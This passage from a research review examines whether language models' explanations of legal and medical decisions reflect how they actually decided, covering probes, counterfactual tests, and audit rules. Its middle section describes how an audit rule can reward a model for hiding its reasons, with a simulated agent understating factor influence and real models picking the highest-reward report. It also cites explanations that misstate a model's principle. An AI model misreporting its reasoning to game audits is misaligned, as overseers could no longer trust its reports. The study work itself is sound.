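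The researchers also tried to find out when each model settled on its verdict. At the end of every sentence, they used the model's internal state to estimate which verdict it favoured, and they treated the verdict as settled once this estimate stopped changing. On the human rights cases, the models named the article again at or after that point in 20 to 70 percent of traces. This is consistent with models repeating the article from the question and then deciding mainly from the facts. But whether a model repeats an article's name is not a reliable sign of whether it is using the article. No model settled on a verdict before first naming the article, but this may only reflect the prompt, which told models to name an authority. They did so in their opening sentence, before the first measurement.

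That instruction also makes the high naming rates unimpressive. In the human rights cases, the question contained the article, so the model only had to repeat it. A grader that gives credit for naming the right authority may mostly be rewarding this repetition.

The samples were small, with 30 cases per model for each pair of authorities and only 10 to 12 contracts in the fairer test. The margin of error for Qwen3 14B's rate of 31 percent in the original human rights sample runs from 14 to 48 percent. All seven models are open, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, changed its verdict in 40 percent of the original human rights cases and 77 percent of the Supreme Court ones, but was not included in the fairer test. Larger commercial models might do better.

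### Changing the facts instead

Changing the facts of a case avoids part of this problem, because the legal question stays the same. FACET, a 2026 working paper by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula, alters the facts of US tort cases, which concern harm such as injuries from negligence, and checks whether models update the factors they cite. According to Sadhu and colleagues, models updated moderately standard factors but not the most standard ones. Their summary gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

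One possible explanation is that models cite the best-known factors regardless of the facts. Suppose a customer slips on a wet supermarket floor, and a model cites the shop's failure to put up a warning sign. If a researcher adds a sign to the facts and the model still cites the failure to warn, its first answer probably didn't depend on the missing sign.

This would be a problem for checks against expert-built knowledge bases, because experts naturally start with the best-known factors. A model that recited those factors out of habit would pass whenever they happened to fit the facts. But the knowledge base can also help expose this habit, because an inference engine can work out which conclusions should change when a fact changes. A researcher could then run the same check on both versions of the case. In the warfarin example, removing warfarin from the record removes the knowledge base's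 reason for extra monitoring. If the model still recommends extra monitoring, the researcher has reason to doubt that the original trace shows how the model decided, even though every step in it was correct.

### Legal factors inside the model

Researchers can also look for the experts' concepts inside the model. As a model reads text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a passage contains a particular legal factor. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026) trained probes for all 26 factors in CATO's catalogue on three small models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

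A language model wrote short passages about trade secrets, and two others checked which factors each passage contained. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 217 of the 220 passages they checked. The researchers trained the probes on about half the passages and tested them on the rest.

They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For every factor in every model, the best probe scored at least 0.998.

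But a classifier that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words, with no access to the models, also scored nearly 1. If passages about security measures tend to contain words such as "password" and "restricted", a probe can succeed by detecting those words in the activations. So the probe result doesn't show that the models represent the legal concept separately from its usual vocabulary.

The study proposes separating the two by testing with passages that keep similar wording but change the legal facts. For example, a passage could describe strict security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff. The wording would suggest CATO's factor for security measures, but the factor wouldn't apply.

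The researchers also split the activations into thousands of separate features and looked for the one that best predicted each factor. These single features had AUCs from 0.86 to 1.00. In the smallest model, however, the same feature best predicted both the factor that someone could reverse-engineer a product and the factor that the defendant actually had. This feature may respond to the topic of reverse engineering, but a lawyer needs to know which factor applies. The probe that used all the activations still distinguished the two factors.

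Even if a probe detected the concept itself, that would not show that the model used the concept to reach its answer. A model may encode the fact that the plaintiff took security measures and still base its answer on something else. Researchers could test this by suppressing or strengthening the relevant feature and checking whether the answer changes. The study leaves this test to future work.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, come closer to measuring what a model uses to reach its judgment. They estimate how combinations of phrases in a case affect a model's legal judgment, much as Liao and colleagues did with combinations of medical findings. They report that even when the output looks correct, a significant portion of the patterns behind it may be misleading or irrelevant. A step check can miss this problem because it compares what the model wrote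 with the rules and doesn't measure which phrases affected the judgment.

### Auditing the factors a model reports

Researchers could also ask a model which parts of the input influenced it, then test its report. Each test requires running the model again on an altered input, so an auditor with many cases can test only some parts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that the way the auditor chooses which parts to test can reward a model for hiding its reasons.

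They also use the word "factor", but for a part of the input, such as a paragraph, a number or a person's age, and not for a pattern that experts have defined. For each factor, the model reports a number p from 0 (no influence) to 1 (decisive). The true influence, Δ, is the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer. An auditor estimates it by making n replacements and recording the share that change the answer, D. The model's score is:

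> score = −(sum of (p − D)² over the checked factors)

The best possible score is 0. Because D is only an estimate, an honest model usually loses something too. Its expected loss on each checked factor has two parts:

> expected loss = (p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ) ÷ n

The first part is zero if the model reports the true influence. The second comes from chance variation in the test, and the model can't reduce it by changing its report. So if the auditor picks factors without looking at the report, the model does best by reporting the true influence.

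If the auditor checks only the factors that the model reports as important, which seems more efficient, the model can avoid the second loss by reporting that nothing mattered, because the auditor will then have nothing to check.

Suppose an input has two factors, each with a true influence of 0.8, and the auditor checks one factor with three replacements. An honest model has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.053. A model that reports zero for both factors has an expected loss of 0.8² + 0.053, or about 0.693, if the auditor checks one anyway. The table shows the expected scores when the auditor reserves different shares of the checks for factors picked at random.

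| Share of checks at random | Honest report | Report of zero for both |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.053 | 0 |
| 10 percent | −0.053 | −0.069 |
| All | −0.053 | −0.693 |

Without random checks, a model does better by staying silent. Reserving 10 percent of all checks for random ones is enough to make honesty the better choice here, without increasing the total. The share needed depends on the case. If each factor had an influence of 0.5, chance variation would hurt an honest model more, and the auditor would have to reserve more than 25 percent. In the study's data, 10 percent was enough in almost all cases.

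The formal proof compares honesty only with reporting zero for everything, so the researchers used a simulated agent to look for subtler distortions. When the auditor chose what to check based entirely on the report, the agent reported 37 percent of factors as having no influence when they had some. When 10 percent of the checks were random, about 98 percent of its reports were honest. The researchers also tried giving a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checked, but the agent then exaggerated the influence of factors that had none.

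Real models responded less consistently. The researchers gave five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families a list of possible reports. When the list included the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest reward, whether or not it was honest. When given only a description of the auditing rule, they chose the honest report much less often, even when it had the highest expected reward. Current models can evidently pick the largest number from a list, but the experiment gives little sign that they work out such a strategy themselves. Training could still push them towards it if the reward depended on this kind of audit.

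The measure of influence also has a weakness, because the auditor changes only one factor at a time. If either of two paragraphs is enough to support an answer, replacing just one doesn't change the answer, so both appear to have no influence. Legal factors often substitute for one another in this way. Nobody appears to have applied the audit to expert-defined factors, but the generated CATO cases would suit it because an auditor could delete a factor from the list and run the model again.

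Training can also reward explanations that look right even when no auditor is involved. *Truthful or Fabricated?* examines preference training, in which a reward model scores both the answer and the explanation. The reward model cannot check whether the explanation matches how the model decided, so training can make explanations less faithful. The paper proposes giving the reward model an estimate of what influenced the answer. Rewards based on knowledge graphs have a similar limitation, because they score only what the model writes.

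### Evidence that explanations are informative

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. In one task, for example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A second model, the predictor, then guessed the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. They measured the improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

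> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, depending on which model wrote the explanations. The conclusion held when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

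The researchers tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack. But the replacements still produced about 90 percent of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

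Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which showed that it wasn't following that principle. On its own, the first explanation might well have passed a check against a book of ethical rules, because the principle is respectable.

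The gain also varied widely by subject, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes. Mayne and colleagues note that their results are averages from settings where models had no clear reason to misreport. Each main task was a choice between two options based on a short list of features, which is much simpler than a legal dispute. A patient or defendant needs to know whether one particular explanation is accurate, which an average gain can't show.

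In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to a common test of faithfulness. Researchers insert a hint into a question and call the trace unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the flagged traces were faithful by other measures.

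Leaving something out of a reasoning trace doesn't make the remaining steps false, and a doctor's notes omit a lot too, but an omission can seriously mislead readers about how the model decided. If a model mentions the patient's symptoms but omits the hint that settled its answer, each step may agree with the knowledge base, and a reader would still expect the model to reach the same diagnosis without the hint.
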